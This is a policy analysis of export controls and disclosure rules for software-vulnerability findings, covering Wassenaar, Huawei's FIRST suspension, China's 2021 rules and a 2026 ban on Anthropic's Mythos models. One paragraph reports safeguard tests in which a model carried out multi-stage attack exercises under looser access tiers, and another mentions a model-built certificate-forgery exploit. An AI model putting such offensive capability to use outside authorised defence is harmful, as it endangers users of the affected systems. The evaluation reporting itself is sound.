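Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win money by breaking into popular products. Hewlett-Packard (HP) sponsored it through its Zero Day Initiative, which bought every flaw the contestants demonstrated and immediately gave the details to the vendor. On 2 September 2015 the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, announced that HP would not take part in that November's mobile-phone contest in Tokyo. He called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the Wassenaar wording (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*).

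HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest because of "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses", according to SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. Jewel Timpe, who managed HP's threat research, told Threatpost that the difficulty was passing research from the contestant to HP and on to the vendor within minutes. HP's resulting worry about sharing the findings is a direct example of the effect that critics fear.

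The damage is hard to measure. HP reportedly spent more than $1 million on legal advice, a figure that Timpe would not confirm and Ruiu insisted was "not a joke". Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway and looked for another sponsor. HP still intended to sponsor the next contest in Vancouver, because Canada had implemented the same international text more clearly. By November 2017 the Zero Day Initiative was back in Tokyo with more than $500,000 in prizes (Gorenc, 2017, *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo*). Wassenaar members changed their text only a month later, so such a contest was possible under the original wording. Timpe called HP's withdrawal "a business and legal risk decision", and a clearer national rule might have prevented the withdrawal.

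### The exemptions

In December 2017 Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for conducting or coordinating its remediation. BIS later copied both definitions into American law.

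The American rule came almost four years later, in October 2021, and took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. BIS estimated that the paperwork would cost exporters $2,520 a year, based on 170 applications at about half an hour each and $30 an hour. That may be a fair estimate for filling in forms, but it excludes legal fees, which were apparently HP's main expense in 2015.

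The rule put the exemption in a note to entry 4E001 on the control list, which covers the technology. For the tools themselves, BIS created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The current text, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, lets exporters send the listed tools to most countries without applying for a licence. The main limits are these:

- The exception does not cover destinations under the strictest embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea.
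- It does not generally cover government users in Group D, a long list of countries that includes China and Russia.
- Private users in China, Russia and some other Group D countries can receive the tools only in certain cases. Banks, insurers, civilian hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies qualify, and so does anyone who receives a tool for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
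- Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

Group D also includes some places friendly to the United States, so BIS lets national response teams in a few of them receive the tools for vulnerability disclosure, incident response and criminal investigations (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Finalizes Changes to New License Exception*, 2022). In 2021 BIS listed Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan as qualifying.

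### Sending a Mythos finding abroad

Suppose an American bank on Lutnick's list of 26 June uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in open-source software whose maintainer lives in Germany. She is not on the list and cannot use the model. The bank needs to know whether it may send her a report of the flaw.

Lutnick's letter of 12 June restricted use of the models, and a maintainer does not use a model by reading a report. But Mythos drafts such reports itself, and if some of a model's answers are controlled technology, as Rozenshtein suggested, forwarding one might be an export. However, the control that best fits a flaw report, 4E001, exempts reports sent for repair. The exemption does not depend on how the sender found the flaw, so the bank can send the report without a licence.

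The answer changes with the recipient, and with whether the bank sends only a report or also a tool:

| Recipient | Flaw report sent for repair | Tool for generating or directing intrusion software |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer or vendor in Germany | no licence | no licence, under ACE |
| Taiwan's national response team | no licence | no licence for disclosure or incident response |
| Private software vendor in China | no licence | no licence for disclosure or incident response; otherwise a licence |
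| Chinese government response team | no licence if it coordinates the repair | licence |
| French hospital that only uses the software | exemption doubtful, but ACE allows it | no licence, under ACE |

The hospital may not be "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", because it can install a patch but cannot write one. This makes no practical difference in France, because ACE covers the report anyway. It would matter in a Group D country for a government ministry that ran the software but did not maintain it. Sanctions can also block a report that the control list does not restrict.

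Including a proof of concept in a vulnerability report usually does not change whether export controls apply. The exploit itself is not controlled, and an explanation of how it works is covered by the same exemption as the rest of the report. However, a product that automatically turns flaws into exploits can be controlled, because entry 4D004 on the control list covers software "specially designed" or modified to generate intrusion software.

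Mythos also turns flaws into exploits, but as a general-purpose model it is probably not "specially designed" for this. If BIS had put Mythos under that entry anyway, ACE would have let Anthropic supply it without a licence to a hospital in Lyon or even a bank in Shanghai. BIS gave banks and hospitals special treatment in its ordinary rule for hacking tools because they need to defend themselves, but Lutnick's first letter made no exception for them.

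The exemption for flaw reports removes them from only one entry on the control list, 4E001, and does not override other controls. If Lutnick wrote another letter that covered a model's answers as well as the model, a company could not rely on the exemption. It also could not rely on it when the government has blacklisted the recipient, as it did with Huawei.

### Huawei's exclusion from FIRST

On 16 May 2019 BIS added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that it considers a security risk. American exporters then needed a licence to send Huawei anything covered by the export rules, including technology they could freely send to others. The requirement could apply to an unpublished report of a flaw in Huawei's own routers.

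The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded to this problem four days later with a *Temporary General License* (2019) that expressly allowed people to tell Huawei about flaws in items that it "owned, possessed, or controlled". The permission covered research needed to keep existing networks and handsets secure. In August BIS extended the licence to 18 November but made it harder to use. According to the *Temporary General License*, exporters now had to get a statement from Huawei that a transaction met the terms before going ahead, whereas previously they had written their own.

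In September 2019, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended Huawei, one of its members, on legal advice and "after extensive consultation", as FierceTelecom reported. FIRST began in 1990, after a computer worm had shown that response teams needed a way to work together. By 2019 it had 492 teams in 92 countries. Members discuss current threats in private groups and exchange data on malicious software automatically.

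Huawei lost access to FIRST's private discussions and automatic data exchange. The Wall Street Journal suggested that this might also make it harder for the company to fix its own products. Other members could still legally write to Huawei about a flaw in one of its routers. But discussions in FIRST often concern an attack in progress or another company's product, and each post goes to every member at once. The licence suited direct reports to Huawei but worked poorly for a forum, where it was impractical to get a statement from Huawei before each message.

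The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2019) blamed the suspension on a lack of clarity in the rules. The experience of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical journals, supports this. The IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers that spring. It let them back after the US government explained that the controls did not apply to publishing, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process*. American companies were also unsure whether they could join standards meetings that Huawei attended. BIS settled the question in June 2020, more than a year after the listing, according to ANSI's *New Rule from Commerce Department Enables US Companies to More Fully Engage*.

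Clarification worked for journals and standards, but Huawei did not return to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the temporary licence but made its permission to tell Huawei about flaws permanent. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (BIS, 2020) attributes this change to "particularly persuasive comments" about security. One commenter had warned that if Huawei could not supply updates, millions of its customers, including some in the United States, would have insecure devices. White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* confirms that the permission still covers only flaws in items that Huawei or its affiliates own, possess or control.

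A directory kept by TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, still listed Huawei's team as outside FIRST when the entry was last updated in November 2025, and dated the end of its membership to 2 September 2019. Since January 2021, the team has been a full member of AfricaCERT, which links response teams in Africa, and OIC-CERT, which links those in Muslim countries. However, a warning that circulates only in FIRST may take longer to reach Huawei, and FIRST's members may hear later about attacks on Huawei equipment.

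American trade law may not be the only reason for such a long absence, because governments' distrust of Huawei went well beyond the Entity List. In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST also told the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky that the team's membership had been suspended. The team complained in *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (Kaspersky ICS CERT, 2022) that this called into question "the fundamental principle of trust" among specialists. Members who suspect that a company passes warnings to a hostile government may prefer to exclude it even when the law lets them include it.

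### China's rules of 2021

China restricts the findings themselves. Three government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, issued the rules on 12 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the current rules for companies in China.

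The Chinese state must be told of a flaw within two days of a bug report, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. ITPro's *China tightens the reins on cyber security* places this duty on anyone in China who finds a flaw, but Mok's summary places it on the companies that supply the product. Independent researchers have more freedom, since Article 6 encourages people to report flaws to the supplier, as HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* shows.

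The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* explains that Article 9 of the regulations forbids sharing information about a flaw with anyone overseas except the product's vendor. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore report a flaw in Windows to Microsoft, but until the flaw is public she cannot send it to ENISA or a foreign response team, or post it in an international forum.

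The American exemption is wider because it covers people who coordinate a repair as well as those who carry it out. The difference matters most when one flaw affects many products. An American finder can send a single report to a foreign coordinator, who warns all the vendors. Under the Chinese rules, the finder has to identify and contact each foreign vendor individually, and may miss some. It is also unclear whether a foreign volunteer who maintains software without a company counts as a vendor.

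These rules give Chinese researchers a reason to share less, but the rules alone are not evidence of how much less foreign vendors now receive. Analysts could measure that from public records, because in their security notices large vendors usually thank the people who reported the flaws. A fall in Chinese names after September 2021 would suggest that Article 9 had discouraged reports to vendors, even though it allows them. Analysts would have to account for American restrictions on Chinese companies in the same period. They would also miss reports to coordinators, which Article 9 forbids and which often leave no public trace.

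The two-day rule also affects flaws that Americans report to Chinese companies. Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw in a Chinese company's product and gives the company the usual 90 days to fix it before publishing. The company has to tell the state within two days, so if the fix takes all 90, Chinese officials know about the flaw 88 days before the public does. The Strategist cites research by the security company Recorded Future, which found that the state very likely examines the flaws it knows about for their value in espionage. Anyone who finds such a flaw has to either accept that risk or leave the product's users exposed.

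### From hacking tools to hosted models

Organisations that lose Mythos may react as HP and FIRST did. Both acted on legal advice before anyone had penalised them, and both worried about passing information to others quickly. In June, lawyers had even less information, because the government had not published Lutnick's letter. A cautious company could have held back a report written by Mythos, even though it was probably allowed to send the report. Such a delay would be hard to detect, because companies do not need to announce that they are holding back a report.

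A ban on a hosted model can also take away a tool that researchers already use, which the earlier controls could not do. After 2013, a researcher who already had a hacking tool kept it, and needed permission only to send it or certain know-how abroad. Huawei's engineers kept their tools after FIRST suspended the company. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 for everyone in one evening. The reports that the model had already written could still go to maintainers, but it stopped producing new ones. The immediate loss from such a ban is therefore the flaws that nobody finds, and neither the Tokyo contest nor Huawei's suspension is much help in estimating that loss.

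Wassenaar members took four years to exempt flaw reports, but BIS did it for Huawei in four days, so officials can write an exemption quickly even in an emergency. When they next restrict a model, they could state in the same letter that anyone may send its findings abroad to people who repair software or coordinate repairs. They would also need to name forums such as FIRST, since BIS's permission for Huawei did not, and FIRST suspended the company while that permission was in force.

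## What happens to a finding when only some countries have the model

An American bank may legally tell a German maintainer about a flaw that Mythos 5 found in her software. She must then confirm the flaw, fix it and get the fix to her users without access to the model.

A country without a Mythos-class model can lose three things. It loses findings if nobody tells its companies and maintainers about flaws in the software they share with everyone else. It loses the tool, because its own people cannot use the model to check a report, test a repair or search code that outsiders may not see. It can also lose knowledge of what the model can do, which regulators need before they can tell banks and hospitals how fast to act. People abroad can still email it findings and knowledge about the model, but that does not let its own people use the model.

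### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is an open-source library that devices use to encrypt their traffic and to check that a website is genuine. For that check, a site presents a certificate, a digital document signed by a trusted authority. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL and built an exploit that let an attacker forge certificates, so that a fake bank website would look real to a customer. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that billions of devices use the library and that its developers had fixed the flaw, now numbered CVE-2026-5194.

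**Discovery** required the model. Anyone can read wolfSSL's code, so users in a country without Mythos lose nothing at this step as long as somebody who has the model searches the library and reports any flaws. But they can't choose what gets searched. Anthropic picked more than 1,000 open-source projects that support much of the internet and of its own infrastructure. A program that only Portuguese town halls use would probably not be among them. Foreign projects do still benefit, and the published findings include flaws in the office suite LibreOffice, whose foundation is in Berlin, and in DHIS2, health-data software developed at the University of Oslo.

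**Checking** means reproducing the flaw, judging how serious it is and looking for an existing fix. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms checks many findings before a report goes out. A maintainer without Mythos can repeat the check by following the steps in the report, but she has to spend her own time on it.

That burden is greater than it looks, because many reports arrive unchecked. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to open-source maintainers by 2 November, including 3,225 that it sent directly, without an independent check. It warns that these may contain false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. The security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix.

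The Swedish developer Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. Garrity (2026) recounts in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Mythos reported five findings in curl. Three were false, one was a bug with no security consequence, and one was a real vulnerability. A maintainer who knows the code can judge such findings without a model, and may judge them better than the model does.

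Access to the model starts to matter at the repair stage. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic includes a candidate patch if it has one and offers to help turn it into a finished fix. A maintainer without access to Mythos can apply the patch and rerun the proof of concept, but she cannot use the model to check whether a slightly different attack still works on the repaired code.

A maintainer without access to the model also cannot use it to look for the same mistake elsewhere. Anthropic's public list has a dozen other records for wolfSSL. Several describe the same general failure as the certificate flaw, in which the library accepts forged or altered data as genuine. With only the first report, a maintainer would have had to find the others with a weaker tool or wait for someone else to find them. An attacker who studied the first patch could have started the same search.

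Models on general sale make up for part of this loss. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying that customers can use them to review code, patch known issues and find flaws in source code they own. A foreign maintainer can also get help from people. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that on 25 June, during the ban, about 20 organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects. The $35 million fund for open-source security that Anthropic announced in August is less useful to her, because it pays out entirely in Claude credits, which she could spend only on weaker models while barred from this one.

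Reading the advisory and installing the fix don't require access to the model. Anyone can read the notice for CVE-2026-5194. But a library like wolfSSL is built into other products, so a router's maker has to add the repaired version to its own software, and the router's owner has to install the update. A delay by either leaves the device open to forgery.

### Systems nobody else may search

Outsiders cannot report flaws in private code they are not allowed to search, so a tax authority that loses access to the model also loses the flaws it would have found in its own database. The United States is well placed because it can use the model on its own systems. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's top technology official said in May that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government.

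A ministry abroad can scan its code with a public model and find many vulnerabilities. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, customers used the publicly sold Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership, because a company can immediately fix a flaw it finds in its own code, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. A ministry with a weaker model and a few good programmers may therefore end up safer than one that has Mythos but nobody to act on the results.

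Rehearsing an attack is harder with a public model because of its safeguards. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten exercises that require a model to plan and carry out an attack in several stages. The ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with the safeguards set for verified defenders, and 34 succeeded with those set for professional attack testers. The model was the same each time, so a foreign team's ability to test its own network depends heavily on which access tier will accept it.

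The model also has uses that produce no finding to share, and a bank without it cannot get those benefits from someone else's report. At one bank in Project Glasswing, for example, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an intruder took over a customer's email and made fake phone calls.

### How many findings end in a fix

Anthropic publishes counts for its own search of open-source software. They cover Mythos Preview, other Mythos-class models and weaker Claude models together.

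| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws, before any human check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from a security mailing list, where a reader copied out Anthropic's dashboard the day after it appeared. Over the 23 weeks between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The comparison is rough because Anthropic found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them in November (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

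In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: the 90-day embargo had not yet ended for most flaws, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people doing the work were overloaded. The first reason has weakened since then, but the third has not. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

These figures suggest that foreign open-source maintainers would lose very few findings under a short ban. On 22 May Anthropic held more than 21,000 unreported candidates. At 150 a week, that queue would last more than two and a half years, or well over a year if half the candidates turned out to be false. If every Mythos model had stopped searching for 18 days in June, Anthropic and its security firms would still have had plenty to send. Maintainers would lose more under a long ban, because the queue would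 eventually run down and a better model would have found flaws that this one missed.

Outsiders have doubted the counts. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch, thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has to withhold some details while the flaws are open. But Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, found problems in what Anthropic had published. In late summer, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the detailed ledger beside it listed only 202 as fixed.

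He also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. The gap matters most to a maintainer with no model and little time, because she has to decide what to fix first, and ratings that label nine reports in ten as urgent give her almost no help.

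Some of the flaws Anthropic finds are fixed without its help. Garrity counted 18 that were already patched when Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck had earlier described a flaw in OpenSSL, another encryption library, which the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic wrote in November that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. So defenders may still find a flaw that Mythos doesn't get to during a ban, but attackers may find it too.

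### Whether partners pass on what they find

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's own search found 5,500 flaws from April to October, compared with the partners' 129,000. More than 33,000 of the combined total have been rated high or critical so far. The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, but nobody outside the company can check that estimate.

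The benefit to a country without the model depends on how many of the 129,000 findings were in software it also uses. When Microsoft finds and repairs a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Nairobi is protected after its next update, but repairing a flaw in JPMorganChase's own payment system protects only JPMorganChase. Anthropic has not published how many findings were of each kind, so the total gives little indication of how much foreign defence benefits.

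Many findings fall in between, such as a flaw that a bank finds in a product that a hundred other banks also bought. For the first weeks of the programme, a partner's contract limited whom it could tell. Anthropic said it had never had a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but had written confidentiality into partners' agreements at their request. The partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and they feared that attackers would target them if their membership became known.

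In the second week of May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally say they were members and could share findings, tools and code. Babu's list of permitted recipients includes security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers and the press, as long as partners follow responsible disclosure norms. Anthropic set no nationality condition for these recipients.

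The new terms removed an obstacle by letting organisations share findings "at their own discretion", but they do not require sharing. A bank in Ohio may warn a bank in Lyon about a flaw in a product they both use, tell only the vendor, or keep quiet because a warning would reveal what it runs itself. If it does not warn the Lyon bank, the Lyon bank would have no way of knowing that the Ohio bank had found a flaw.

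Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers of connected products on the EU market to report a flaw, but only once attackers are actively using it. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The report goes to one national CSIRT and normally to ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, although it may delay in exceptional cases on security grounds.

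NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that a manufacturer must report a flaw in somebody else's component once it confirms that the flaw affects its own product. A router maker would therefore have to report the wolfSSL flaw if attackers used it against its routers.

The duty applies regardless of who has Mythos, so it would protect European response teams from one effect of another ban. But it falls on manufacturers, so a finder such as the bank in Ohio has no obligation to Europe under this law. It also covers only flaws that attackers are known to be using, which excludes most Mythos findings. The duty had not yet begun in June, so during the ban even exploited flaws were reported to European authorities under weaker rules.

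### What a briefing can and cannot replace

Knowledge of what the model can do is the easiest of the three things to share. The Irish Times lists China among the countries represented on the Financial Stability Board, which Anthropic agreed to brief in May. The company was apparently willing to tell Chinese officials, along with the board's other members, what a model they could not use might do to banks.

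The article describes only a plan, and both the board and Anthropic declined to comment, so it does not show that the briefing took place. Anthropic had also agreed to give "high-level briefings" to other bodies outside the United States, including the European Commission. Such a briefing almost has to stay at a high level, because telling two dozen governments where an unpatched flaw is would give each of them a possible weapon. A finance ministry could learn from the briefing that its banks should install patches faster, but not which of their systems would fail first.

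Canada's bank regulator sent banks a warning of this general kind on 29 April. It told technology and risk chiefs by email that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", according to *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026). It attached a set of sound practices, part of which the government blacked out when it released the email. A bank can act on such a warning with the staff and tools it already has.

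Japan went furthest, because it sought both the knowledge and the tool. On 13 May, CNA's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* cited a Nikkei report that the banking arms of Mitsubishi UFJ, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho would get Mythos by about the end of the month. The banks had probably heard this from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was in Tokyo the day before. A month later, Bessent led the calls that ended in the ban.

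Japan began preparing before it had the model. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, set up a 36-member working group that includes the big banks, the central bank and the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* reports that Mizuho's head of information security chairs the group and that its tasks include contingency plans. On 22 May the financial regulator and the Bank of Japan issued a joint emergency directive. *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) attributes the directive partly to warnings from UK AISI and the Bank of Spain. The regulator urged banks to deal with their largest risks first and to keep verifying users after they log in.

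None of that stopped on 12 June. If the three banks had received Mythos Preview on schedule, they may have kept it as well, since Anthropic left its other models running. By August they also had other possible suppliers. Katayama had announced in June that they were eligible for advanced tools from several companies, including Google, and OpenAI had promised some Japanese banks its own security model. Counting the flaws each bank found and repaired per month, first with its old tools and then with Mythos, would show what the model added. The count needs to include repairs because a bank could find twice as many flaws with Mythos and still fix only as many as before.

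A regulator who only hears from Anthropic that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws cannot tell how serious they are, and Garrity's comparison suggests that many were less serious than Claude had rated them. To test such a claim, the regulator needs access to the model or to someone trusted who has it, which is one reason allies valued UK AISI's early access.

### A maintainer with 300 reports

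In an example with invented figures, a maintainer in Germany receives 300 valid reports of flaws on one day, and the finder will publish the details after 90 days. With Mythos she can check and repair 30 a week, so she finishes in 10 weeks. Working alone she manages 10 a week, which leaves about 170 flaws unrepaired when the details are published.

| Invented case | Finishes on | Still open on day 90 | Still open on day 30 |
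|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | day 210 | 171 | 257 |
| With the model throughout | day 70 | 0 | 171 |
| Model missing for the first 18 days | day 82 | 0 | 223 |

A maintainer without the model clears about 129 of 300 vulnerability reports in 90 days. The finder then publishes the other 171, which attackers can still use against her users. If she had the model, she would clear all 300 with 20 days to spare.

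An 18-day interruption delays her by 12 days, because she keeps working at a third of her usual speed without the model. In general, if her rate falls from *f* to *s* for *L* days, she finishes *L*(1 − *s*/*f*) days later. The number of reports does not affect the delay unless she finishes before the model comes back. In this example she could lose the model for up to 30 days and still meet the deadline, so a ban like the one in June would delay her but leave nobody exposed at publication.

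A ban that cuts off Mythos for the first 18 days does no damage under the current 90-day deadline, but it would under Anthropic's coming 30-day limit. If all 300 flaws are serious and the new limit applies, even a maintainer who has Mythos throughout will have 171 open when the time runs out, as many as a maintainer without it has after 90 days today. She works three times as fast but has a third of the time. Losing the model for the first 18 days would leave 51 more flaws open at publication.

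Anthropic's policy softens this. The company can give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days, and it says it tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. A maintainer who can handle 10 reports a week would then get about 10 a week and miss no deadlines. The remaining flaws would wait in Anthropic's queue instead of the maintainer's, but attackers could still find them in the software.

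Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, will also cut its disclosure deadline, from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Google and Anthropic argue that a flaw no longer stays secret for three months now that other people's models can find it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins fears that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up", as ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports. Anthropic answers that models can now help to write the fixes, but this is a much weaker answer for maintainers whose countries are cut off from the best models.

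### When installation is the slow step

The result changes again if users install fixes more slowly than the maintainer produces them. Suppose a hospital runs her software and has to test every fix on its medical equipment, so it can install only 8 a week (another invented figure). Even without Mythos she produces 10 a week, more than the hospital can install. The ban therefore makes no difference to this hospital, which finishes after about 263 days whether she has the model throughout, loses it for 18 days or never has it.

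The model may even make the hospital slightly less safe for a while. On day 70, the hospital has installed 80 fixes in every case and remains open to 220 flaws. If the maintainer worked alone, 20 of those flaws have a published patch and 200 are still secret. If she had Mythos, all 220 have a published patch, and an attacker with a capable model can use each patch to work out the flaw behind it. Anthropic has written that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from published flaws that only some devices have patched. Repairing the software is still worthwhile, because every user who installs patches quickly is safer and the secret flaws may not stay secret. But faster repair protects a slow hospital only if the hospital also installs patches faster.

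Most organisations install fixes in batches, through updates that contain everything the maintainer has finished so far. This can hide the effect of a ban or magnify it. Suppose the hospital updates every 90 days. If the next update falls on day 90, a maintainer who lost Mythos for 18 days will have finished all 300 repairs, and the hospital gets them all. If it falls on day 75, she will have finished only 270, and the hospital gets the other 30 in the following update, so her 12-day delay leaves those 30 flaws unfixed for an extra three months.

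Where installation is slow, a government worried about foreign hospitals would do more good by paying for staff to test and install updates than by arguing over access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* lists closing the gap between a patch's release and its installation as its first piece of advice. Like UK AISI, the company also recommends stricter logins and full network records, which don't require an AI model and help even when no patch is available.

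### Looking for harm from the June ban

Legion LegalTech's lawsuit and Axios's remark about allies' cyber capabilities are the two public complaints that come closest to describing harm, but neither describes an attack. To show that the ban let an attack succeed, an investigator would need to know which flaw the attackers used, that a Mythos model would have found it, and that the victim or the vendor would have searched that code during the weeks of the ban. Anthropic could test the second point by running Mythos 5 on the version of the software in use on 12 June.

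Most of the damage is also likely to have come after the ban ended. If a serious open-source flaw takes two weeks to patch, and users take a few more weeks to install the patch, a discovery on 15 June would have protected few of them before the end of the month. Any attack that the lost searches would have prevented is therefore more likely to have happened in July or later. The exception is private code, where a bank, for example, might find and fix a flaw within days.

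The number of lost findings should be easier to establish. Anthropic publishes the discovery date of every open-source flaw it has reported, and visitors to its dashboard can filter the findings by date. A clear drop in discoveries between 12 and 30 June, compared with the weeks before and after, would suggest that the ban interrupted the search. If there is no drop, the likely reasons are that Mythos Preview remained in use or that Anthropic's American staff kept using the newer model. This comparison would not cover the partners' own systems, where most of the verified flaws were. Anthropic would need separate weekly totals from its American and foreign partners to measure the effect there.
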